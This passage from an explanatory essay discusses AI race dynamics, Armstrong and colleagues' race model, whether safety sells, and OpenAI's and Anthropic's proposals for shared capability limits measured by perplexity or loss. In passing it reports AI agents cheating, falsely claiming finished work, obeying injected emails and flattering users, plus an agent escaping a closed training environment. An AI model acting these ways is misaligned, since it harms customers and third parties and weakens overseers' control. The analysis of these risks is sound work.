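In Armstrong and colleagues' model, $\mu$ sets how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions. When $\mu$ is 1, skipping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When $\mu$ is 4, capability counts for four times as much, and the risk is lower because a strong team can be careful and still stay ahead. They concluded that more teams, more enmity between teams, and more knowledge of one another's progress can each increase the danger.

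Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, $\mu$ is 4, and each team values a competitor's success half as much as its own, the risk is about 5% with two teams and 4% with five. The winner is less likely to take every precaution with five teams (76%) than with two (86%). But a winner that does cut precautions usually cuts fewer when there are five teams, so its average chance of causing a disaster is one in six rather than one in three.

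The percentages are not forecasts, because the model differs from competition between today's developers. It has no customers and only one winner, and the first failure ends the race, so teams have no near misses to learn from. The model does explain why a company might cut precautions that its leaders believe in, because being careful protects nobody if a less careful team wins.

### When safety sells

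Some kinds of safety help a developer compete because customers will pay for them, although the race model assumes that safety slows a developer down. An agent that deletes a colleague's files, claims to have finished work it hasn't done or obeys a stranger's email is a bad product. A chemical plant can harm neighbors who buy nothing from it, but these failures directly harm the customer, who has a reason to change supplier after the second or third time.

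The tracker fits this argument fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, and their models also cheat least. If precautions against cheating made models much less capable, we would expect the models that cheat least to lag behind. Google's newest models are the best at resisting prompt injection, which matters a great deal to a company that sells email and office software. These patterns could have other causes, though. The largest developers have the money to work on everything at once, and a more capable model may cheat less because it can do the task honestly.

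Competition pushes developers to fix only the problems that customers notice and dislike. The flattering version of GPT-4o had good ratings in trials with users, so a developer that went by what its customers liked would have kept it. Customers also gain little when a developer protects third parties such as Hugging Face from its models. A developer might make its agents very reliable for paying customers and still spend too little on test environments that customers never see.

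The breach seems to have harmed OpenAI mostly through the company's own response. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says that it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". If so, OpenAI's caution after the incident hurt it more than its customers' reaction did, whereas for the market to select for safety, incidents must hurt a developer more than caution does.

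### Proposals to limit the race

By the autumn, the leading developers were asking for a way to slow down together. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's position on September 9. Two days later, Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for developers to pace frontier AI development together.

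On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still argue that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, but they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared to keep cautious developers from being left behind, as they are in the race model.

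A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th word before seeing it, then over $N$ words

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where $L$ is called the loss. (Models actually predict pieces of words.) A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a value that nobody may go below without showing that people can still monitor the model.

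Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he said this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, this openness can increase the danger, because a leader that knows its rival is close will cut its precautions. Openness is safer with a limit that binds every developer, since none of them then gains by rushing past it. But a shared limit also requires some openness, because otherwise nobody would trust it.

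Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published its own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model only after the first stage of training, before the model learns to solve problems and write code through reinforcement learning. It therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, and a developer could stay within the limit by doing less of the first stage and more of the second. That shift would be bad for safety if OpenAI and Anthropic are right that rewards for cheating during reinforcement learning contributed to the breaches.

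Anthropic had already suggested other measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to the actual worry than a single number, but harder for an outsider to verify. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to its internal systems so that they can check such figures and report incidents.

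As Constantin points out, the OpenAI proposal doesn't yet say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In this respect it resembles the early years of Responsible Care more than the nuclear industry's INPO, which sent inspectors and was backed by a regulator. The developers with the most to gain from ignoring a limit may also never agree to it. The best downloadable models are only some months behind the leaders, so a long pause by three American companies could let developers who had promised nothing take the lead.
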